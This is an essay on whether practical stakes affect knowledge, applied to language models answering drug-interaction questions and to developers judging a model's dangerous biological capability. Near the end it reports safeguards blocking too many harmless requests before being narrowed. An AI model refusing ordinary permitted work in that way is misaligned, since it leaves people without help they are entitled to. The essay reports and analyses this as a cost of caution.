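In Jessica Brown's counterexample, which Kim reports, a surgeon has studied a patient's chart and knows that the left kidney is the one to remove, but it is reasonable for her to look again just before she operates. The counterexample is good because denying that she knows this would implausibly imply that surgeons lose a great deal of their knowledge just before operating. A defender could reply that the second look is a routine that prevents rare disasters over thousands of operations, not a sign of doubt about this patient. But the pharmacist could say the same about looking up every pair of drugs, and then she might know that this pair is safe.

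McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a possible compromise in which knowledge does bring reasons for action, but something else about a high-stakes situation can defeat them. The pharmacist would then know that the drugs are safe together and still be wrong to act on that knowledge.

### Does the pharmacist even believe it?

One could also resist the argument by accepting that the pharmacist doesn't know, but explaining this by her lack of belief. Knowing something involves believing it, so stakes could affect whether someone knows something by affecting whether they believe it, without changing how much evidence knowledge requires.

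*Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (Weatherson 2005) develops this idea with another pair of passengers, Harry and Louise, who hear someone say that a train is a local, the kind they need. Passengers often get this wrong, so both should be about 90% confident. If the train is an express, each will get home a few minutes late. Louise wouldn't much mind, but Harry would miss the start of his daughter's soccer game. So Louise should board, and Harry should wait for the next train. Weatherson agrees with Fantl and McGrath that only Louise is justified in believing the train is a local. But both are justified in having the same confidence, and he concludes that the stakes affect whether that confidence amounts to a belief.

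His account of belief is roughly that you believe a claim if taking it for granted would not change any of your preferences. Write *A* ≥<sub>*q*</sub> *B* to mean that, given *q*, you think option *A* is at least as good as option *B*. Then

you believe *p* if and only if, for all *A*, *B* and *q*: *A* ≥<sub>*q*</sub> *B* exactly when *A* ≥<sub>*p* and *q*</sub> *B*.

The pharmacist would rather check than give the drugs. If she took it for granted that they were safe together, she would rather give them. Since taking that for granted would change her preference, she doesn't believe that they are safe together. The reader would do the same thing whether or not he took that for granted, so he does believe it.

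Weatherson counts only options that are really open to a person and that she takes seriously. Without that limit, nobody would believe that statues don't wave. A bet could cost you a penny if a statue does not wave back at you and bring you eternal life in paradise if it does, through some freak quantum event. You should take that bet, but you wouldn't if you took it for granted that statues don't wave.

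Dorit Ganson takes a similar view in *Evidentialism and pragmatic constraints on outright belief*, where she holds that believing a claim outright requires at least enough confidence to be willing to act as if it were true in one's circumstances. In the later *Great Expectations*, she argues that confidence above a threshold is not sufficient. Her detective, Sherlock, has 10,000 murder suspects on a cruise ship: a chef, a plumber called Joe, and 9,998 lawyers. At first he is 99.99% confident that the chef is innocent, but he can't just believe it and send the chef home, because he could say the same of every suspect. Then he finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a chamber that hardly anyone but a plumber can get into. He now believes that Joe did it, and therefore that the chef didn't, even though his confidence in the chef's innocence has dropped to 99.91% because the chef could have got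 into the chamber more easily than any lawyer.

Anyone who wants to infer a language model's beliefs from its probabilities faces the same difficulty, and must also show that the model has credences and that they can be measured. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, the experimental techniques for measuring them may not track the truth. Weatherson's account also requires preferences. A model that only answers questions has few options, such as answering without qualification, answering with a warning, or declining. Suppose that it answers without qualification when a reader asks about the two drugs, but adds "please check this" when a user mentions a patient, and that its credence is the same in both conversations.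 If these responses reflect preferences, then on that account the model believes the claim in the first conversation but not in the second. Whether it lied could then depend on the stakes too.

The belief view does not cover every case. Kim points out that we can stipulate that both of Fantl and McGrath's passengers believe the train stops at Foxboro and get on it. Matt still seems not to know. Likewise, a careless pharmacist might be quite ready to hand over the drugs. On Weatherson's account, she believes they are safe together, for one of two reasons. She may be more than 97% confident, in which case her confidence is unjustified. Or she may have the right confidence but not care enough about the patient. Her confidence is then exactly what her evidence supports, and it is hard to see why she doesn't know the drugs are safe together, although her conscientious colleague doesn't even believe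 they are.

### Knowing more by caring less

Critics have raised this point against every version of pragmatic encroachment. Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore, quoted in Grimm's *Knowledge, Practical Interests, and Rising Tides*, imagine someone who wants to know whether penguins eat fish. Normally she would have to study penguins, but if knowledge depends on interests, she could instead drink or take heroin until she stopped caring about penguins, which would lower the standard for knowing. Gillian Russell and John Doris make the same objection: "Not giving a damn, however enviable in other respects, should not be knowledge-making."

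Knowledge would also come and go with people's plans. Fantl and McGrath accept this. If you don't know whether the train stops at Foxboro and then hear that your interview there is cancelled, their view implies that you now know, unless something else prevents it. They reply that purists have to accept changes that feel just as odd. Suppose you know that a politician you support has not taken money from her foundation. Hackers publish emails in which she appears to discuss doing so, and you no longer know. Then the emails turn out to be forgeries. On a purist account, you can know again and return at once to full confidence, but this feels too quick. Fantl and McGrath suggest that the possibility of error may stay on our minds and mislead us, both here and in the train case.

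The comparison shows that a feeling of oddness is not decisive, but it doesn't make the two cases equally acceptable. Discovering the forgery provides evidence about the politician, whereas the cancelled interview has no bearing on where the train stops. A purist can explain why knowledge returns in the first case and doesn't need to explain the second.

Baumann, in *What's a(t) stake?*, adds a problem about deduction. He imagines standing beside an icy lake with his enemy, who weighs the same as he does. Since he has little to lose if his enemy falls in, he may know that the ice will hold his enemy. Obviously, the ice will then hold him too. But he has a great deal to lose if it doesn't, so he may not know that it will, even after deducing it from things he does know.

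### When the stakes rise and it becomes fine to act

Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne, in *Knowledge, Practical Adequacy, and Stakes* (2019), show that the slogan "the higher the stakes, the harder it is to know" doesn't fit the argument from action for pragmatic encroachment. That argument is about whether what you should do would change if your epistemic position on a claim were perfect. If it wouldn't, the claim is *practically adequate* for you.

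According to Fantl and McGrath, Anderson and Hawthorne measure the stakes by the largest regret a choice could bring, meaning the most by which it could turn out worse than the alternative. The pharmacist's figures show how this measure can differ from practical adequacy. She gains 1 by relying on the answer if it is right and loses 99 if it is wrong, so her largest possible regret is 99 and her threshold is 0.99. Now suppose that the patient is in severe pain and nothing else will relieve it promptly, so the gain from a right answer rises to 9. The largest possible regret is still 99, but the threshold falls to 99/108, or about 0.92, so she should now give the drugs. If we double both figures, the largest regret rises to 198 and the threshold remains 0.92. Her largest possible regret is then twice what it was at the start, but her threshold is lower, so she may act on an answer that she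 could not act on before.

If being allowed to act were enough to restore the pharmacist's knowledge, she would gain knowledge of pharmacology from the patient's pain. Anderson and Hawthorne give similar examples. A man who urgently needs to deposit a check learns that if he waits in line on Friday he will miss his son's birthday party, which makes it reasonable to go on Saturday instead. They find it bizarre that this should give him knowledge of the bank's Saturday hours, and equally bizarre that a passenger should come to know where a train stops because an attendant wants $500 to answer the question.

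Fantl and McGrath reply that they never accepted the slogan. They claim only that in some pairs of cases a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge, and one such pair is enough to refute purism. They also deny that the father can rely, in the relevant sense, on the bank's being open. People who rely on a claim rest content that it is true and feel relieved that they needn't check further. It would be strange for the father to hear the date of the party and conclude that he can now take the bank's Saturday opening for granted. He is taking a sensible gamble, and so is the pharmacist who treats the patient's pain, who would be wise to watch for a reaction.

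This is a good reply, but it makes meeting the threshold set by the stakes only a necessary condition for relying on a claim. Someone who falls below the threshold still can't rely on the claim, so the argument that the pharmacist doesn't know is unaffected. But someone above it may not be able to rely on the claim either, so Fantl and McGrath need a reason other than the arithmetic to say that the curious reader knows.

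By the time of *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, Weatherson (2011) was defending the view that interests affect knowledge, and he held that what matters is strictly the odds at which a person has to bet. This fits the cost threshold, which depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) says that he knows what he had for breakfast but wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one. He accepts that people often lose knowledge when it is trivial to check before acting, even if little is at stake. A pharmacist with interaction software on her screen might then not know something that a colleague without the software knows, until she runs the check.

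### Three things that "stakes" can mean

Baumann thinks participants in the debate have failed to distinguish three kinds of stakes, and his distinctions help show what the argument from action can support.

*Event-stakes* are what you stand to gain or lose from how things turn out, whatever you do. If a tornado may hit your house, your event-stakes are the difference in value between the tornado hitting and missing, multiplied by the probability that it hits. Baumann finds it hard to say whether event-stakes affect knowledge at all. Someone who has just bought a beach house has much more to lose from a tornado than someone who has just sold one, but it isn't clear that the buyer needs better evidence to know that the tornado will miss.

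*Knowledge-stakes* are the difference in value between acting on a particular claim when it is true and acting on it when it is false, multiplied by the probability that it is false. They are (1 + 9) × 0.03 = 0.3 for the curious reader and (1 + 99) × 0.03 = 3 for the hospital. Baumann holds that these are the stakes that matter for knowledge, if any do.

*Action-stakes* concern how much better one available option is than another. Baumann thinks a formula by Jeffrey Sanford Russell captures them. With our figures, the formula gives the ratio *L*/*G*, which is 9 for the reader and 99 for the hospital.

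Baumann separates the last two by imagining a fork where one road leads to heaven and the other to hell, with even odds as to which is which. A traveller who acts on the claim that heaven is to the left risks going to hell, so the knowledge-stakes are enormous. But neither road is a better bet, and on Russell's formula the stakes are only 1, much lower than for someone deciding when to deposit a check.

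Knowledge-stakes and action-stakes also diverge in the case of the pharmacist with the patient in pain. When her gain rises from 1 to 9, her knowledge-stakes rise slightly, from 3 to 3.24, while her action-stakes fall from 99 to 11. The argument from action is about what a person may do, so it supports a link between knowledge and action-stakes. Someone who thinks that knowledge depends on Baumann's knowledge-stakes needs a different argument. They also need to avoid counting the evidence twice. Baumann's formula includes the chance of error, so a more accurate model would both strengthen the pharmacist's evidence and lower her stakes.

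Baumann clarifies the view but doesn't endorse it. He points out that acting on the claim that significant climate change is under way means taking drastic measures, which would be a big loss if the claim were false. But we plainly know that the claim is true, and the size of that loss seems irrelevant to whether we know it.

### Whose stakes?

In the cases so far, the person whose knowledge is in question has also been the one with something to lose. Stephen Grimm gives an example in which they are different people. Hannah believes her bank will be open on Saturday because it was open on a Saturday two months ago. Neither she nor the people judging whether she knows this have a pressing need to go. But Allan, a colleague of theirs, will be evicted if he can't deposit his paycheck in time, and he has just asked them about the bank. They then hear Hannah explain what she believes and why.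 Grimm thinks they would naturally deny that she knows, even if she turns out to be right.

If this is correct, it is a problem for Hawthorne and Stanley, who count only the subject's stakes, because Hannah has little at stake. It is also a problem for anyone who counts only the attributor's stakes. Grimm proposes a "rising tides" account, on which higher stakes for the subject, the attributor or certain third parties can raise the standard for knowing.

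He supports this with Edward Craig's story about why people have a concept of knowledge. People need information from each other, such as which mushrooms are fit to eat, so they need a way to mark good informants. At first, each person would have called an informant good if she was reliable enough for that person's own purposes. But since people pass on information and recommendations, they would start to consider one another's needs. The standard would settle at a level suited to the normal stakes of people who might depend on the information. Normal stakes vary by topic, so it takes more to know that a beach has no strong riptides than to know a neighbour's phone number.

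This also answers the objection about caring less. A person who drinks until she no longer cares about penguins doesn't lower the standard, because other people's stakes keep it high.

Grimm then has to stop the standard from rising without limit, since one can always imagine somebody whose life depends on a phone number. He says that only people who "might actually" rely on the belief count, not those who "merely might". He compares this to leaving a bowl of peanuts on a coffee table. You needn't remove it just because you can imagine a visitor with an allergy, but you should consider removing it if a friend with an allergy has said he may drop in. Even then, you may leave it there if you had told him about the peanuts and warned him not to come.

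### One set of weights and four candidates

To apply the argument from action to a language model, we need an action by the model, and the obvious one is telling people, without a warning, that the drugs are safe together. If the model knows that they are, it is permitted to do this, and if too much depends on the answer, it is not. But the argument also needs somebody who gains or loses from the telling, and there are at least four candidates. Each has different implications when a single set of weights (the model's parameters) serves a student and a hospital at the same time.

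**The model's own stakes** are the natural choice for Hawthorne and Stanley, since the model is the subject. But a model may have no interests, in which case *G* and *L* are both zero and the threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*) is undefined. One could say that a subject with nothing to lose faces the lowest standard. The model would then know almost anything that it gets right fairly often, an extreme case of knowing more by caring less. Or one could say that the argument doesn't apply to such a subject, so stakes never affect what the model knows. On either option, the verdict about the weights is the same for everybody, but the patient's safety doesn't affect it.

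Human informants usually have a stake in what they tell people because they care about the people they talk to. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) describes cooperative speakers as caring about getting things right for their conversational partners, and regards this as a kind of respect. A pharmacist with nothing to lose personally still has a stake in the patient's health because she cares about it. If a model cares about nothing, it can't acquire stakes this way.

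If the user's stakes count, the same weights would both know and not know that the drugs are safe together, because the student has little to lose and the hospital has a lot. Kim reports that Baron Reed and Keith DeRose have raised this problem about a person who is in two practical situations at once. That is unusual for people, but a popular chatbot is in thousands of practical situations every second.

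If the student and the hospital send the same words, the model performs the same computation in both conversations. Treating each conversation as a separate subject to avoid the contradiction therefore leaves nothing in either one that corresponds to the difference in knowledge. Saying that the model "knows for the student" but doesn't "know for the hospital" gives up the idea that knowing is a single relation between a subject and a claim. A contextualist doesn't have this problem, because the student and the hospital are different speakers who can mean different things by "know".

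The user's stakes have a clear role if we ask what the *user* knows after reading the answer. The student and the pharmacist are different subjects with different stakes, so one can know while the other doesn't. For many purposes, what the user knows is the more useful question, but answering it doesn't settle what the model knows.

One option is to count the developer's stakes, since a wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit or damage its reputation. A model usually has one developer, so this gives a single verdict for a set of weights. But the developer's losses may have little to do with the patient's. If the developer bought insurance against lawsuits, its losses would fall, and the model might come to know that the drugs are safe together. If two companies ran identical copies of the weights and only one had insurance, one copy might know this and the other might not. The developer's stakes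 are relevant to whether it should release the model, but they are a poor guide to what the model knows.

**The community's stakes.** Grimm's account fits language models better than the others. It doesn't require the model to have interests, and it gives a single verdict for each claim, based on the highest stakes among the people who might actually rely on the answer. So a model that is right 97% of the time does not know that the two drugs are safe together, whether the student or the hospital is asking. With the same accuracy, it may know the title of a film's sequel, because hardly anyone has much to lose if it is wrong. The student might find this too strict about the drugs, but he can still decide to rely on the answer.

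Grimm's limit creates a difficulty for chatbots. He can reasonably assume that nobody with a life at stake will ever ask him for the 323rd number in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas, but a chatbot's developer can assume much less about who will ask. If ten million people ask for a phone number and one in a million has a life at stake, that is about ten people. Cases that "merely might" arise for one human informant will arise for a model with enough users, so the standard for knowing will be very high on almost every topic. A popular model could then know less than an identical model with few users.

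A developer could try to keep the standard from rising by warning hospitals not to rely on the model, as Grimm's host warns the friend with the allergy. How much this helps depends on whether the hospitals listen. If pharmacists use the model anyway, they are still people who might rely on it, just as a host who knows his friend is coming despite the warning still has some reason to put the peanuts away.

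Grimm's account also doesn't remove all of the instability. Suppose that for months only students have used the model, and no one else was likely to. Then a hospital signs up on Monday. The model's weights and its answer about the two drugs haven't changed since Sunday, but on his account it no longer knows that the drugs are safe together. If the hospital cancels its subscription on Friday and no other hospital is interested, the model will know it again.

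## Could the standard for knowing stay fixed while we demand more proof?

Classic invariantists hold that the hospital's subscription doesn't affect what the model knows. If the model knew on Sunday that the two drugs were safe together, it still knew on Monday, because its weights, its answer and the drugs hadn't changed. The subscription only means that a mistake could do more harm. That is a reason to check the answer more carefully, and perhaps to stop telling people that the model knows it.

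Invariantists agree that the standard is fixed but disagree about how high it is. Sceptical invariantists set it so high that hardly anyone knows anything. Most others set it low enough for people to know what day it is and where they parked. For the drug example, suppose a model knows a claim if the claim is true and the model gets at least 95% of questions of that kind right. This standard is crude because it ignores whether models have beliefs, but it is enough to test whether a fixed standard can explain how people talk and act. By this standard, the model that is right 97% of the time knows the drugs are safe together, whether the reader or the hospital is asking.

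Invariantists then have to explain why people talk as if the standard moved, as the husband at the bank did.

### A true statement can mislead

If a driver who is almost out of petrol stops you and you say "There's a garage round the corner", he will assume it's open. If you know it's shut, you have said something true but misled him. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by saying that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation, which includes being relevant.

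In *Contesting Contextualism*, Rysiew (2005) explains "know" in the same way. "She knows that the shop is shut" means at least that the shop is shut, that she believes it, and that she is in a good epistemic position. People who say it usually also want to convey that her position is good enough for the purpose at hand, which may be casual chat or a large bet.

Suppose a pharmacist asks whether anyone needs to look up the two drugs, and a colleague answers, "The model knows they're safe together." She assumes his answer is relevant to her question, so she takes him to mean that the model's position is good enough to make looking them up unnecessary. That is false, because 97% is below the hospital's threshold of 99%. His answer was literally true, but he shouldn't have given it.

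On Rysiew's account, the husband's "I don't know" is literally false, because his visit two weeks ago is good enough for knowledge. But it conveys the important truth that he can't rule out the possibility his wife has just raised, that the bank has changed its hours.

DeRose objects that one could save any theory this way. He imagines a "crazed philosopher of language" who says that married men are bachelors too, and that calling them bachelors is merely misleading. To exclude such theories, DeRose allows someone to explain away an apparent falsehood only if people's intuitions conflict to begin with and a general rule of conversation accounts for the misleading suggestion. The bachelor theory fails the first condition, because nobody has conflicting intuitions about whether married men are bachelors. "It's possible that the shop is shut" meets both conditions. When you know that the shop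 is shut, it seems wrong to say this, but it seems just as wrong to say that it's not possible. People also generally make the stronger of two claims they are in a position to make, so your weaker remark suggests that you don't know.

Rysiew thinks that "know" passes as well. It seems wrong to say that you know you aren't a brain in a vat, but it also seems wrong to say that you don't know it, since you know you have hands and such a brain has none. And "be relevant" is as general as any rule of conversation.

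DeRose's better objection is that the invariantist has to explain why a *false* sentence seems true in the high-stakes story. Outside irony and exaggeration, people try not to say false things, even to get a truth across. Rysiew replies that people seldom separate what a sentence means from what they use it to convey, so the husband doesn't notice that he has said something false. This is similar to the blindness that made contextualism hard to believe, but Rysiew's version is more familiar. The mother in Pynn's example doesn't notice that she has literally promised her child immortality, but she would see it at once if someone pointed it out.

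### "It knows, but we must check"

If you only suggested that the garage was open, you can take the suggestion back without sounding odd, as in "There's a garage round the corner, but it's shut." If "the model knows" only suggests that nobody needs to check, it should be just as natural to say, "The model knows that they're safe together, but we must check." Most people find this sentence at least a little strange, and Rysiew's account alone doesn't explain why.

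A better explanation of the oddness is that nobody can know a falsehood, so anyone who says that the model knows the drugs are safe together has also said that they are safe together. If people should assert only what they know, the speaker has presented herself as knowing this and then added that she needs to find out. "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is" is strange for the same reason, although both parts may well be true. The sentence about the drugs can be true too, but a person who needs to check isn't in a position to say it.

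The strangeness should then disappear once she has checked, and it does. After the interaction software confirms that the drugs are safe together, she can naturally say, "The model knew, but we were right to check." This is some evidence for a fixed standard. Anyone who thinks the hospital's stakes stopped the model from knowing has to call the remark false, because the stakes were highest just before the check. The remark counts less against contextualists, who can say that the standard dropped when the doubt was settled.

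The same separation weakens the argument from action to pragmatic encroachment, which relies on the premise that if the pharmacist knows the drugs are safe together, she may give them. Boyd (2016), in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, argues that this confuses whether a person knows something with whether she acts responsibly on what she knows. Acting responsibly requires that she can give a reason to believe that she knows it. The pharmacist may know the drugs are safe together and still act irresponsibly in giving them, because she can't show that she knows.

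A hospital can reasonably ask the pharmacist to show that she knows an answer, even if she does know it. Suppose the model answers 100 such questions. By the 95% standard, it knows the answers to 97 and is wrong about the other three, but she can't tell from the answers which three. Each time she gives the drugs without checking, she is treating the answer as one of the 97. Asking for proof that it is one of them doesn't deny that the 97 count as knowledge.

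In *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value*, Pascal Engel considers whether stakes might affect belief, justification or knowledge, and rejects the idea that epistemic standards change with the stakes. On his view, practical concerns can influence which beliefs people form and how they inquire, but not how we evaluate the result. For example, the hospital's stakes are a good reason to run a second test on the model, but they don't affect how well the test results support the model's answers.

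On Engel's view, high stakes can even lead people to know more, because those with a lot to lose look harder. The main difficulty is that knowing something seems to settle the question, and it is odd to keep investigating a settled question. But people often recheck things they know. They go back to a front door they know they locked, and the surgeon in Brown's example looks at the chart again before removing the kidney.

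### The attribution is a hypothesis too

Even if the standard for knowing is fixed, the hospital still has to decide when to accept that the model meets it in a particular case. The model can know that the drugs are safe together only if they are, so the probability that it knows can't be higher than the probability that they are safe, which is 97% before anyone checks. A hospital that wants to be 99% sure before it says "the model knows" therefore can't say so yet, even if knowing requires only 95% reliability.

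The classic argument that such decisions depend on the cost of error is about science in general. In 1953, many philosophers accepted that values influence which problems scientists choose to study, but thought that they had no place in the testing of hypotheses. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they do:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
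2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner's examples are a drug and a batch of belt buckles. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less sure before accepting that the buckles aren't defective. Statistics still leaves us to choose how much risk of a mistake to tolerate. Statisticians commonly used cut-offs of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, but the textbook Rudner quotes says there is "nothing sacred" about these values. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable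 chain reaction would follow, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

An invariantist can agree with all of this. Whether the drug contains a lethal dose doesn't depend on anyone's values, and Rudner's claim is only about when to accept that the drug contains no such dose. *Pragmatic Encroachment* points out that acceptance, for Rudner, seems to be something we can decide on, and that Fantl, McGrath, Hawthorne and Stanley later made similar claims about knowledge itself. The invariantist applies Rudner's claim only to acceptance. She treats "the model knows that these drugs are safe together" as one more hypothesis, and the worse an error would be, the more evidence she asks for before accepting it.

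### Why not just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Rudner's argument showed instead that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and has to decide whether to accept the hypothesis that the batch is free from active virus. How bad a mistake would be depends on what the vaccine is for, which isn't part of the hypothesis. The evidence could be good enough for a vet to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but not for a physician to give it to children, so either verdict would be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys.

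Jeffrey proposes that the scientist report the probability that the batch is clean and let the physician and the vet each decide. Alternatively, she could make a separate decision for each of them. A published error rate would likewise let the trivia site and the hospital decide for themselves. It would also avoid the main drawback of Grimm's account, on which a student has to accept a standard that suits the hospital.

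Rudner had already answered this suggestion. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. That is consistent, but it leaves unclear what scientists are doing when they publish a number. Suppose someone tests a model on 10,000 drug questions, and the graders are sure that 9,600 answers are right and 250 are wrong, but can't agree about the other 150. The model's accuracy is between 96% and 97.5%. The tester can report that range, but she has still decided how sure a grader must be and that the test questions are similar enough to the hospital's. If she is wrong about either, patients could be harmed, so she has reason to be more careful than she would be with a test about films.

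Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, because they have to communicate their results in some particular form and for practical reasons can't do so without making value judgments. Steele also draws on the difference between private and public decisions. An adviser can privately hold a vague or complicated opinion, but she has to settle on some words for her report.

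Jeffrey admitted that his view also needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it doesn't look much like science as practised, since books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations without giving a probability for each. Still, his advice is good for anyone who tests models for many users. A tester who reports an error rate makes fewer decisions for other people than one who reports only that the model "knows", even if she can't avoid making some. His advice is less useful when one organisation has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model without extra safeguards, because somebody has to weigh the drawbacks of each choice.

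### The costlier error sets the direction

Rudner's examples can give the impression that higher stakes always call for more evidence before we say that a model knows something. But there are two ways to be wrong about what a model knows. Let *q* be the probability that it has the knowledge in question, *C* the cost of wrongly crediting it with that knowledge, and *D* the cost of wrongly denying it. Crediting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C* and denying it has an expected cost of *qD*, so we should credit it when

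*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

This is the cost threshold again, with *C* in place of *L* and *D* in place of *G*. Raising *C* raises the threshold for saying that the model knows something, and raising *D* lowers it.

For the hospital relying on a medical answer, wrongly saying that the model knows the answer is 99 times as bad as wrongly saying that it doesn't. The bar is therefore 99%, as before, and 97% falls short.

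Now the pharmacist looks the drugs up. Suppose her software correctly clears 95% of safe pairs and wrongly clears 10% of pairs that interact, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Out of 10,000 pairs that the model calls safe, 9,700 are safe, and the software clears 9,215 of them. The other 300 interact, and the software clears 30 of those. So if it clears this pair, the probability that the drugs are safe together is 9,215/9,245, or about 99.7%. By the fixed 95% standard, that is also the probability that the model knew. The check gave the hospital the proof it wanted without changing the model or the standard for knowing. It would have added less if the model and the software had relied on the same faulty review.

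**Deciding whether a model has dangerous knowledge.** Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it knows enough biology to give a novice serious help in making a weapon. "Knows" is loose here, because a model that is right 80% of the time might be dangerous without meeting anyone's standard for knowledge. The developer is really judging whether the model can help. Wrongly concluding that it can leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards and block some legitimate research. If the developer wrongly concludes that it can't, the released model could contribute to mass deaths. Suppose the harm from the first error is 1 and the harm from the second is 999, which is surely too low. The bar for treating the model as dangerous is then a probability of 0.001 that it can help.

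At a probability of 5%, adding the safeguards has an expected loss of 0.95, while leaving them out has an expected loss of about 50. The developer should add them even though the model is probably harmless. If the loss from the worse error had been 99 instead of 999, the bar would have been 0.01, so raising the stakes tenfold lowered the bar tenfold. The developer now needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the model is safe before leaving the safeguards out, up from 99%. This assumes that the safeguards would prevent all of the harm. If they would prevent half of it, *D* is about half as big and the bar is about 0.002.

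Acting on a probability of 5% doesn't require anyone to believe the model is dangerous. Jeffrey makes this point with Plato's example of Socrates, who argues that we should inquire even though we may never find knowledge. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is valuable enough, inquiring can be rational when the chance of success is as low as 0.001. The faith this involves is "commitment to a line of action", not agreement that a thesis is true.

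This case is a problem for the view that higher stakes simply raise the standard for knowing. On that view, the more harm a model's answers about biology could do, the harder it would be for the model to know any biology, and the easier it would be for its developer to say truthfully that it doesn't. Greater danger should make that denial harder to justify. Defenders of the view can avoid this result by counting only the harm of relying on a false biological claim, not the harm of being wrong about the model. A contextualist could also say that safety testers use "know" in an undemanding sense. But if the standard for knowing stays fixed and only the standard of proof changes, the same rule covers both the hospital case and the weapon case.

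### When developers could not rule it out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this decision in May 2025. Its policy requires stricter protections when a model reaches certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below them. The second condition puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model *lacks* the knowledge. Anthropic had been able to make that claim about its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not about Claude Opus 4. So it released Opus 4 with the stricter protections while saying that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The protections included filters that block a narrow class of information about weapons, and more than 100 security controls, many of them meant to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic might remove the protections if further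 tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." He said the company wanted to lean towards caution when it couldn't rule the risk out.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Experts in biodefence gave much higher marks to the plans of people who had used the Claude 4 models, and found far fewer critical failures in them. But writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. In a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight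 people and fairly basic tasks, the company found no sign that an earlier Claude helped, though the people without it did surprisingly well. Results like these don't establish that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, but they do make it unreasonable to be 99.9% sure that it couldn't.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-5 later in 2025. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as having that capability and turned on the matching safeguards.

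By 2026, the uncertainty had moved to a more demanding threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold now covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic said that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it went further and judged that Mythos 5.1 *has* CB-1 capabilities. It again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and released the general-use version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before.

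A company can treat a model as dangerous on a probability of a few per cent, but it should say that the model is dangerous only when it has good evidence. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its wording. In July 2026, it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and chemistry, while its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

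Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 is harder to assess. It is a denial, which needs very strong evidence when wrongly denying dangerous knowledge is the worse error. No developer can ethically test whether its model could help develop and release a new pathogen, so a developer can always point to a step that nobody has shown the model can do. This is a good reason not to announce that the model has crossed the threshold, but it does little to justify acting as if it hasn't. "Some uncertainty" could also mean 2% or 30%, and a reader would need to know which before comparing it with any threshold. Even a rough probability would have been more informative, as Jeffrey would have said.

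In other ways, the company has moved in Jeffrey's direction. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. The company also makes separate decisions for different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. These organisations are like Jeffrey's vet, who could use a vaccine that wasn't safe enough for children.

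The less serious error still does harm. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Narrower blocks make *C* smaller, which lowers the bar for treating a model as dangerous. So a developer that stops fewer harmless requests has reason to use its safeguards on weaker evidence than before.

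## Do people in fact ask for more when more is at stake?

Contextualists argue largely from what people would naturally say in stories set at a bank or an airport, and DeRose has called this the best kind of evidence anyone could have for contextualism. At first, philosophers mostly consulted their own reactions. Since about 2010, researchers have asked members of the public about the stories, and whether stakes affect the answers depends on how the researchers ask.

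### Asking whether a character knows

The most direct method is to give people a story like DeRose's and ask whether the character knows that the bank will be open. One group reads a version in which little depends on whether the bank will be open, and another reads a version in which a lot does. The character has the same evidence in both, so researchers call this an *evidence-fixed* design. If stakes affect how people use "know", fewer people in the second group should say that he knows.

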